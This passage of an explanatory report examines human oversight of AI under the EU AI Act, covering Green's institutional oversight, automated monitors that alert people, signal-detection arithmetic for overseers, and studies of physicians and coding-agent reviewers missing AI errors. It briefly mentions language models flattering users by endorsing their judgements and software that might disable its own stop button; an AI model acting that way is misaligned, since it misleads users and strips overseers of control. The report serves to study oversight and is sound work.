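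Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who put a system into use to the people who operate it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green does not entirely excuse the investigators, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had put the system into use.

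Better overseers would not solve every problem of this kind. Even if the investigators had caught every false match, the police would still have been using facial recognition to watch the city's residents, which Green regards as unjust in itself. He adds that effective oversight could make such a system harder to oppose, since its defenders could point out how rarely it led to a mistaken arrest.

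### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which a government agency has to justify an algorithm before adopting it. The process has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses are ruled out however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

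| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that they can perform their role. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, who can be tested quickly and cheaply, and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that people can oversee it as expected. It should then keep monitoring, for example by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often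 for one racial group than for another.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do when they make regulations.

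This reverses the burden of proof. An agency could no longer assume that oversight works until an accident shows otherwise, and its leaders would have to sign a justification that others could later hold against them. Still, a council can approve a popular but flawed algorithm, and Green concedes that nobody has yet worked out how to get strong public participation. Overseers may also perform worse after a year on the job than they did in an experiment. Approval in advance can't correct an individual decision, so an agency that passes both stages will often still need people to watch the algorithm at runtime.

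Institutional oversight is therefore less of an alternative to human oversight than its name suggests. Green says that governments should not simply remove human overseers. Sterz and colleagues cite his criticism and try to specify what overseers need to be effective, which an agency could then test in its experiments. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* places human and institutional oversight at different levels of an organisation.

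Green disagrees with Manheim and Homewood about the role of oversight in deciding whether to use an AI system at all. Green considers this decision the first task of institutional oversight. Manheim and Homewood say that better oversight can't settle it, and leave it to broader risk management and public debate.

### The people around the overseer

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that research and the AI Act have concentrated too much on the relationship between one person and one machine, and that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. She draws on the organisational researchers Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that expertise develops through dealings with others, in fields that include radiology, policing and law, and is not a fixed stock of knowledge that a professional carries from place to place. If so, a hospital can't secure good oversight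 just by choosing a well-qualified radiologist.

Banks names three important relationships: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. AI may weaken the relationships among professionals. A radiologist who would once have shown a difficult scan to a colleague may not bother if the tool gives a confident score, and so may never hear that others have seen the tool make the same mistake. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did on average, and users preferred the models that did so. She infers that professionals who rely on such models may become less willing to accept criticism. That seems plausible for doctors who consult a chatbot, but less so for those who use a tool that only marks scans.

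The second relationship matters because each side has knowledge the other lacks. Radiologists know which findings are urgent, and developers know what data they used to train the tool. Banks suggests that professionals help collect and repair data and monitor models with technical staff. This resembles Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer, but Banks focuses more on whether the people in it talk to each other.

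Her account explains what makes oversight good, not what oversight is, so it does not compete with the other definitions. In the Dagstuhl group's terms, most of these relationships are enablers. But they show how an organisation could assign a competent person, as the AI Act requires, and still get poor oversight because that person works alone. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks similarly concludes that overseeing decision-support systems in court is too big a task for the judges who use them to do alone.

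### Who has the duty and what goes on record

Much of this dispute is about words. The table shows how the same activities in the hospital would be classified under three sets of terms, if we extend Green's from government agencies to hospitals.

| Activity | Dagstuhl definition | Manheim and Homewood | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior radiologist corrects a result before anyone acts on it | Oversight | Control, or active oversight | Human oversight |
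| A committee reviews last month's errors | Not a typical case of oversight | Passive oversight | Part of institutional oversight |
| The hospital decides whether to adopt the tool | Not oversight | A matter for broader risk management | Institutional oversight |

Other authors' usage mostly favours the Dagstuhl wording. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) says that people should be involved at every stage of AI development, but that human oversight in a narrower sense usually refers to personnel who oversee a system at runtime. A primer on AI agents from the Social Science Research Council lists knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention as the four components of effective oversight. The primer thus treats control as part of oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood treat the two as separate.

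The choice of definition affects whom an organisation makes responsible for oversight. A hospital that follows Manheim and Homewood's main definition would naturally choose a committee or a board, while one that follows the Dagstuhl definition would choose a doctor on shift. Under the AI Act, the committee would not be enough, because Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard an output or stop the system. A committee that meets once a month may have plenty of authority, but it isn't present when an AI tool misses a bleed. In a chapter that Leiden University (2026) summarises, the legal scholar Melanie Fink examines how the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment make this oversight effective.

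Manheim and Homewood do not suggest that such a committee would be enough. They want organisations to record each method of supervision separately, using a standard form. The hospital might fill it in as follows for its monthly review:

| Entry on the form | Monthly review of the CT tool |
|---|---|
| Method | A committee studies the results that radiologists overrode |
| Timing and type | After the event; oversight |
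| Risks it addresses | Drift, and repeated errors on one type of scan |
| Human involvement | Two senior radiologists and the safety officer |
| Conditions for it to work | Radiologists record every override |
| Ways it can fail | Bleeds that nobody noticed never reach the committee |
| Plan for reviewing the method | Twice a year, compare the records with a random sample of scans |

A reader of this form can see at once that the review doesn't protect today's patients, and will look for another form that describes what does. In a blog post on the paper, *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, Manheim writes that developers who can't explain their oversight in this kind of detail have only "a story". He also claims that almost nobody provides sufficient oversight for any application of AI. He offers no survey to support this, though one would be difficult to conduct if, as he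 complains, companies rarely explain what they do.

The paper also adapts a five-level scale from Microsoft for rating how well an organisation supervises its AI. At the lowest level, teams don't define the risks or publish what they do about them, and Manheim and Homewood dismiss any controls these teams have as "safety-washing". At the highest level, teams address all the relevant risks they know of, publish their measures before using the system even internally, and keep watching for new risks.

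For organisations with no better measure, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose senior radiologists check half of the CT tool's results, notice 80 per cent of the missed bleeds among them, and correct three quarters of those in time. The radiologists would then protect 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 30 per cent, of the patients whose bleeds the tool missed. The monthly committee might cover more scans and notice more errors, but its remediation rate is close to zero for patients who have already gone home, so the product is also close to zero.

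## Where oversight ends and other safeguards begin

Manheim and Homewood's form describes each method of supervision separately. The EU AI Act places human oversight in a sequence with other safeguards and divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Article 9 on risk management, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the duties of deployers matter most for where oversight ends.

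### Articles 9, 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as of July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify and estimate the risks that may arise when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must also take account of risks that come to light after release. It then chooses measures in this order:

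1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

The developer of the CT tool might first retrain it on more scans with small bleeds, then make it reject blurred images, and finally warn hospitals that it performs badly after brain surgery. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, has to be acceptable. Article 9 doesn't name human oversight, but arranging for people to oversee the tool would fit the second step, and training them would fit the third.

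Article 14 directs oversight "in particular" at residual risks, so they are its main target but not its only one. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. According to the European Commission's text, the provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The CT developer might display the images next to the score and add an override button. It might also instruct hospitals to have a radiologist check every unmarked scan before the patient goes home.

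Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital, as the deployer, must choose qualified overseers and give them the necessary support, but it may otherwise organise its own staff and resources as it likes.

The provider thus meets its Article 14 duty at design time, while the oversight this duty makes possible happens at runtime. Oversight can therefore be a design requirement in one article and a staff assignment in another. A regulator can see that a hospital appointed and trained someone, but Bauer, the founder of a compliance firm, calls this a poor proxy for the ability to override the system in a paper on liability, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

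The provider's risk management under Article 9 continues after the sale. If hospitals report that radiologists regularly overlook the same kind of error, the provider has to evaluate that risk and may have to redesign the tool or its display.

### The dates and the European standard

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as a CT tool that needs third-party assessment as a medical device. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

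If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could buy a CT tool in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to oversee it, as long as the tool first went on sale before August 2028 and its design has not changed significantly since. This exemption gives the provider a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would reduce errors.

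The Commission can also relax Articles 9 to 15 for products if other EU law protects people equally well. This could affect the design duty in Article 14 but not the duties in Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign overseers.

A European standard on human oversight is being drafted. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies have shortened their procedure, a step CEN and CENELEC (2025) called exceptional and temporary. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive vote, with a target of late 2026. Spain's AI supervisory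 agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline for use in the meantime.

In its headings, the draft distinguishes three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time available to react and situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Retrospective review is at best an atypical case of oversight under the Dagstuhl definition. It can still fit Article 14, because the tool remains in use during the review, as when a senior radiologist goes through last week's results.

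The standard's writers have also separated oversight from related safeguards. According to Nannini and colleagues, a single working draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight in January 2026. By May, logging had a separate part, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The August draft has only human oversight in its title.

### Four tests

We can turn the Dagstuhl definition into four tests: whether people carry out the activity, whether they do so while the system is in use, whether they monitor the system with the power to intervene, and whether they aim to reduce risk. The table applies these tests to twelve common safeguards. "During use" means while the hospital is running the system, because the provider's runtime would include nearly everything after release.

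| Safeguard | By people? | During use? | Monitoring with power to intervene? | To reduce risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not oversight |
| Data governance, such as checking that training scans represent all patients | Yes | Mostly no | No | Yes | Not oversight |
| Pre-release testing | Yes, with software | No | Testers can demand changes, but no patient depends on the output yet | Yes | Not oversight |
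| Alignment training, which shapes a model towards the goals people intend | Partly | No | People may rate outputs, but not outputs in real use | Yes | Not oversight |
| Limits on use, such as excluding scans taken after brain surgery | Yes | People usually set them in advance | Only if someone watches the results and revises the limits | Yes | Hard case |
| Staff training | Yes | Usually no | No | Yes | Enabler |
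| Interfaces and stop buttons | No | Yes | They give a person the means | Yes | Enabler |
| Automated filters and monitors | No | Yes | Yes, but by software | Yes | Hard case if they alert a person |
| Logging | No | Yes | No, it only creates a record | Partly; also for accountability | Enabler |
| Audits | Yes | Usually no | Auditors examine past results and rarely control current ones | Partly; also for accountability | Usually not oversight |
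| Appeals | Yes | Usually after the decision | The reviewer can reverse a decision but waits for a complaint | Partly; also for fairness to the individual | Hard case |
| Incident reporting | Yes | After a failure | No, it prompts others to act | Yes | Not oversight by itself |

A safeguard that fails these tests may still protect people better than oversight does. For example, good tool design still works when staff are tired at the end of a shift. The table only shows which measures a hospital can't present as oversight when an inspector asks who is monitoring the tool.

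The fourth test excludes very little, because every safeguard by definition aims to reduce risk. It matters mainly for activities with another purpose, such as a manager monitoring the tool only to see whether it speeds up the department.

Timing alone doesn't identify oversight either. The European Union's 2026 regulation also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has taken adequate steps to prevent this. The possible steps listed in the preamble include design-time measures, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests, and runtime measures, such as prompt guardrails and content filters. A filter that blocks an image before anyone sees it acts when an overseer might, but without any person monitoring the system.

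The law sets different training requirements for overseers and other staff. Since the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers must have the competence and training their role requires. A hospital could meet the first duty with an online course for all employees and still fail the second if the senior radiologist overseeing its CT tool has never learned where the tool goes wrong.

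Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but logs protect people only if someone reads them.

### Automated monitors that alert a person

Suppose the CT tool misreads some scans, and the hospital buys a second program to check its results. If this program withholds doubtful results by itself, it is an automated filter and doesn't provide human oversight, no matter how many errors it stops. If it displays a warning while a radiologist is reviewing the scan anyway, it is an enabler of human oversight. A program that does all the monitoring and alerts a radiologist only when it detects a possible error is harder to classify.

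There are good reasons to call this arrangement human oversight. The person still judges whether there is a problem, decides what to do and does it, which are three of the four steps in Gaube and colleagues' loop. The Dagstuhl group on autonomous driving accepted a remote overseer who waits for vehicles to call. According to Langer and colleagues, the group on hiring allowed either automated thresholds or manual checks for detecting inadequate outputs. The draft European standard has a category for interventions after an alert. For systems that produce thousands of outputs an hour, this arrangement may be the only practical way to involve a person.

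The main objection is that the person sees only what the software selects. Suppose the monitor flags 500 scans, including 120 of the 200 that the tool misread, and the radiologist corrects 108 of those 120. The hospital can truthfully report that its radiologist corrects 90 per cent of the errors in flagged scans, but this amounts to only 54 per cent of all the errors. Of the 200 patients whose scans were misread, 92 still have a wrong result, including 80 whose scans the radiologist never saw. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor the system's operation, including to detect anomalies, and a radiologist who sees only flagged scans can't do this for the other scans.

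Arguably, a person oversees the 500 flagged scans, while software alone protects the other 9,500 patients. Whether anyone oversees the tool as a whole depends on whether people can find out what the monitor misses. If a radiologist also reads a random 5 per cent of the unflagged scans, this sample of 475 will contain about four of the 80 hidden errors. That won't help the other 76 patients, but it will show the hospital that the monitor is missing errors. The hospital can then change the monitor's threshold, though a more sensitive monitor will also raise more false alarms.

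The monitor is less useful if it shares the tool's weaknesses. Bauer models a related problem, in which a client has to establish that an AI system's work has failed. In the model, the chance of doing so is θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the chance when the checking system is independent, ξ is the degree to which the two systems rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of errors that AI systems have in common. If θ₀ is 0.8, κ is 0.5 and ξ is 1 (both systems rely entirely on the same model), the chance falls to 0.4. Similarly, if a hospital buys a tool and a monitor that were trained on the same scans, the monitor may miss the same bleeds as the tool.

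The person who receives the alert also needs the power to act on it. Bauer reports that, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who can't actually overturn its output. By the same reasoning, alerting a doctor with read-only access would not turn an automated monitor into human oversight.

### Built-in limits, suspension and appeals

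The AI Act does not clearly separate oversight from safer design. Under Recital 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu edition), oversight measures should, where appropriate, ensure that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its human operator.

Some constraints of this kind are hard to describe as oversight. Preventing the CT tool from issuing a result for a blurred scan protects patients whether or not anyone is watching, so by the four tests it is safer design. A constraint that stops software from disabling its own stop button is an enabler, because it preserves a person's power to intervene. Both can count as oversight measures under the Act, which uses that term for anything the provider builds in to meet Article 14, while the Dagstuhl definition covers only what people do. A provider could list ten constraints under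 "human oversight" in its documentation without giving the overseer anything to look at. The guardrails that companies set for AI agents raise the same difficulty.

Limits on use are closer to oversight when people keep revising them in response to results, as in Baum and Laux's anticipatory correction. A limit that a hospital sets once and never revisits is only a deployment decision.

Article 26 separates two duties that could both count as oversight under the four tests. The deployer must assign overseers, and it must also monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. A hospital safety officer who does this work watches the tool, can have it switched off and aims to protect patients, so the officer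 passes all four tests if the monitoring happens during use. Yet the Act covers this work in a different paragraph from oversight. One difference is that the monitoring duty falls on the hospital as an organisation, whereas the hospital must assign oversight to particular people. It could give both tasks to the same officer.

The duty to report serious incidents is in the same paragraph but is easier to classify, because telling the provider about a missed bleed doesn't change that patient's treatment. The report may lead the provider to warn other hospitals, whose overseers can then act.

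Appeals are harder to classify. If an overseer who waits for an alarm is monitoring, then a bank employee who waits for complaints about rejected loans may be monitoring too, since both respond to a signal and can reverse a result. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Lauber-Rönsberg included the review of contested outputs among many forms of human involvement, but stressed that the Act's concept of oversight covers only some of them.

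The best reason to treat appeals as a separate safeguard is that they depend on the affected person to act. People usually complain after the decision has taken effect, and only if they suspect a mistake. A rejected loan applicant knows about the rejection, but a patient with a missed bleed goes home believing that the scan was clear. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. An appeal can reduce the harm, for example if the bank grants the loan a week late, but a bank that relied only on appeals would depend on its customers to find its errors.

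### How one layer changes the work of another

Safeguards affect each other, so their combined benefit isn't just the sum of their separate benefits. Suppose an earlier version of the CT tool misread 400 of 10,000 scans, and a design fix reduced this to 200. The number of errors left after oversight is the number the tool makes multiplied by the share the overseer misses.

| Situation | Errors by the tool | Share the overseer catches | Errors left |
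|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 400 | 70% | 120 |
| After the fix, if the overseer catches the same share | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| After the fix, if the remaining errors are harder to catch | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The fix would remove 60 of the final errors if the overseer kept catching 70 per cent of errors, but only 20 if the catch rate fell to 50 per cent.

The catch rate can fall even when the overseer works as well as before. Suppose the fix removed the 200 easiest errors, such as large bleeds that any radiologist would notice. The overseer still catches 100 of the 200 difficult errors that remain, the same number as before the fix. Since they originally caught 280 errors, 180 of those must have been easy ones. The fix therefore removed 180 errors that the overseer would have corrected anyway and 20 that would have reached patients.

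If the overseer had caught all 200 easy errors, they would have caught only 80 of the difficult ones, or 40 per cent, and the fix would have left the number of final errors at 120. That number could have risen only if the overseer also became worse at catching the difficult errors, for example by paying less attention to a tool that now seemed more reliable.

The fix does more than prevent 20 errors, though. It also saves the overseer 180 corrections, each of which takes time and might come too late. On shifts without an overseer, it would prevent 200 wrong results per 10,000 scans. This supports the order in Article 9, which puts design first.

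Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the requirements interact. A provider that tested the new version without an overseer and then applied the overseer's old catch rate would predict 60 final errors instead of 100. Providers must test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, but a test of the tool alone can't reveal this mistake. The Dagstuhl group on evaluation suggested measuring an AI system's performance both with and without oversight. For the CT tool, this would mean having radiologists work with each new version before judging whether it is safer.

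### Whether relying on oversight weakens other safeguards

The same calculation could give a provider an excuse to skip the redesign. If the hospital's radiologists already catch most of the errors, an expensive redesign would prevent only 20 final errors in 10,000 scans. The legal scholar Melanie Fink worries that relying on human oversight can weaken other safeguards and leave the overseer liable when something goes wrong. A provider that expects doctors to take the blame may then have less reason to pay for a better tool.

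Other researchers share part of this concern. The Dagstuhl group on hiring named overreliance on oversight as a challenge. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) on human oversight examines the assumptions that operators can do the task and will have appropriate intentions. If either assumption is false, a provider that left errors for the overseer to catch has weakened one safeguard without gaining another.

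The AI Act treats oversight as an addition to other safeguards. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, regardless of who will oversee the system later. The Act's requirements on data, accuracy and robustness also apply independently of oversight. A provider that skipped a feasible fix because it expected doctors to catch the errors could therefore breach Article 9 even if the doctors caught every one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly describes oversight as one important control among wider governance measures.

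This answers the objection that the Act allows oversight to replace safer design, but the wording still leaves room for a provider to rely too much on oversight. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify whether to count it before or after an overseer's corrections. Before the fix, a provider could try to justify only the 120 errors that radiologists would miss, or it might have to justify all 400, depending on which reading applies. The draft European standard has a heading on limits to residual risk where deployers carry out oversight measures, so the final version may help settle the question.

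The other requirements may also do less to reduce risk than their number suggests. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) extracted 87 requirements from the Act's section on high-risk systems. Four raters with backgrounds in AI sorted them into requirements on AI-specific risks, organisational processes and documentation. Only a minority directly addressed AI-specific risks. One of the others, for example, requires the instructions to include the provider's contact details. The count doesn't measure importance, since one requirement on accuracy may protect more patients than ten on documents, but it does show that a provider could fulfil much of the list without making its tool more accurate.

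The reply is weaker on liability. The Act helps by placing its duties on organisations. If a radiologist has no time to check results, this is evidence that the hospital failed to provide the support Article 26 requires. The TechDispatch likewise calls on organisations to give overseers enough time and fair working conditions. But none of these three articles determines who compensates an injured patient.

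Bauer notes that the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025. The main remaining EU instrument is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It obliges parties to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or caused the damage, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should make it easier to hold the maker of a faulty CT tool liable, and so reduce the pressure to blame the radiologist. The maker can still argue that the tool was safe under proper oversight and that the radiologist should have seen the bleed.

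To answer that argument, a hospital needs a record of all the tool's errors, including those someone corrected. If the hospital counts only the 120 errors that reached patients, all of them will look like failures of oversight, and nobody will see that the tool made 400.

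## Whether people can detect and correct errors at runtime

Radiologists who review an AI tool's results sometimes change correct ones, so a hospital that counts only the errors they catch measures only part of their effect. An overseer who corrects one wrong result and spoils three right ones has monitored the tool and intervened, but has left patients worse off. The runtime definition of oversight is useful in practice only if people can improve results overall when they intervene.

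In their 2024 paper on inaccurate and unfair outputs, Langer and colleagues treat the overseer's work as signal detection. Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how people pick out a signal, such as a faint sound, from background noise.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In oversight, the signal is an error by the AI system. Each output is right or wrong, and the overseer either intervenes or leaves it alone, so there are four possible outcomes:

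| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

These terms describe the overseer's performance, not the tool's. If the CT tool fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist finds it, that counts as a hit for the radiologist.

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs on which the overseer intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which they do. Neither means much without the other, since a doctor who reversed every AI result would have a hit rate of 100 per cent but also a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent.

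The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so the overseer has to decide how suspicious an output must look before they act. In the simple version that *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes, the impressions in each group follow a normal distribution, and both distributions have the same spread. Two numbers then describe an overseer:

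- Sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures how much evidence the overseer wants before intervening.

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An overseer with a d′ of 0 intervenes on right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means the overseer leans towards leaving outputs alone, and a negative c means they lean towards intervening.

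A hospital can change one of these numbers without the other. If it tells its doctors to be more suspicious of the tool, c falls, and they will catch more errors but also reverse more correct results. To raise d′, it has to give them something that helps them tell errors from correct results, such as the patient's earlier scans.

### How an overseer can add errors

Suppose the CT tool labels 10,000 scans as bleed or no bleed and gets 200 wrong. A radiologist reviews every result and reverses those that seem wrong, which include 70 per cent of the wrong results (the hit rate) and 5 per cent of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 2.17, which means the radiologist is fairly good at spotting errors, and a c of about 0.56, which means the radiologist is somewhat reluctant to intervene.

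The radiologist corrects 140 of the 200 errors but also reverses 5 per cent of the 9,800 correct results, which adds 490 new errors. With the 60 errors that the radiologist missed, the hospital ends up with 550, compared with 200 if nobody had intervened.

To break even, the radiologist must spoil no more results than they correct. If p is the share of the tool's results that are wrong, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate is:

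hit rate × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.4 per cent. The limit falls as the tool improves. If the developer cut the errors from 200 to 20, the same radiologist could reverse only about 0.14 per cent of the correct results before adding more errors than they corrected.

A more cautious criterion would help only a little. With a d′ of 2.17, the radiologist minimises the number of wrong results by intervening only when an error is very likely. They would then correct about 48 of the tool's errors, let the other three quarters through, and spoil about 20 correct results, leaving 172 results wrong.

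Changing what happens after the radiologist has doubts helps more. Suppose the 630 doubtful results go to a second radiologist, who works independently and has the same hit and false-alarm rates, and the hospital reverses a result only if both doctors think it is wrong. The hospital would then correct 98 errors and wrongly reverse about 25 correct results.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
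|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One radiologist reverses every doubtful result | 140 | 490 | 550 |
| The same radiologist uses the best criterion | 48 | 20 | 172 |
| A second radiologist must agree | 98 | 25 | 127 |

The second reading adds 630 reviews, about 6 per cent of the scans. Its benefit also depends on the second doctor judging independently. If that doctor always agreed with the first, the hospital would still have 550 wrong results. If the second doctor endorses 70 per cent of the correct reversals, they do more good than harm as long as they endorse fewer than 20 per cent of the unnecessary ones.

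These totals count all wrong results equally, even though a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm about a healthy patient may lead to another scan. The radiologist who leaves 550 wrong results would still reduce the total harm if the errors they corrected would have done, on average, more than 3.5 times as much harm as the errors they introduced. An inspector therefore needs to know the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, how often the tool is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

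### Doctors with a failing tool

An experiment with heart sounds comes close to this model. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but made its accuracy fall in stages, from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60 per cent on the next ten, 50 per cent on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

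When the system was at its best, the physicians' final answers were right 81 per cent of the time, but would have been right 90 per cent of the time if they had accepted all of its advice. These averages imply that they rejected at least 9.5 per cent of the correct recommendations, and more if they also caught some of the wrong ones. Even a physician who caught every error would have done worse than the system alone if they rejected more than 11 per cent of its correct recommendations.

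When the system was always wrong, 58 per cent of the physicians' final answers were right. Since there were only two possible answers, this is also their hit rate, and they accepted the other 42 per cent of the wrong recommendations. In this block, the researchers had added a further clue by pairing each sound with a picture of a different recording.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the system's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to keep people thinking for themselves. It did not help. In the last block, these physicians were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. Many of them must therefore have started with the right answer and then given it up.

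Only 6 of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Real failures are usually less extreme than a fall to zero within 40 cases, and may be harder to notice. But a doctor at the bedside knows more than these participants, who could not examine the patient or see any vital signs. The experiment shows that medical training and the power to overrule advice are not enough for reliable oversight, though its hit rate of 58 per cent applies only to this task.

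### Errors in work that looks finished

An overseer who checks a long piece of work must decide which parts to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program directly. For each participant, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and code that passed the checks despite a "silent" defect in two. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

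Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). They had not accepted the other 43 without looking. The table shows how much progress they made.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
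| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants learned nothing from rerunning the supplied example or from testing a cancelled charge. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. Five participants in the experiment produced evidence of this kind but did not see what it meant.

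Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, but this doesn't show that more time would have helped on the others, because participants who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it.

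Expertise seems to matter more in this study than in the heart-sound study, where the physicians' experience made no difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Checking can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In two studies, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) asked people to judge answers by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. In the second study, participants researched the answers online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

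The first study had 192 participants and used difficult questions that the model answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. Participants estimated the probability of each of two possible answers before and after a conversation with the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. These arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. The result fits the arithmetic of the CT example, because the benefit of the arguments when the model is wrong, which is a minority of cases, has to outweigh any confusion they cause when it is right.

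### Unfair recommendations

Overseers are also supposed to catch discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether the system was fair or biased.

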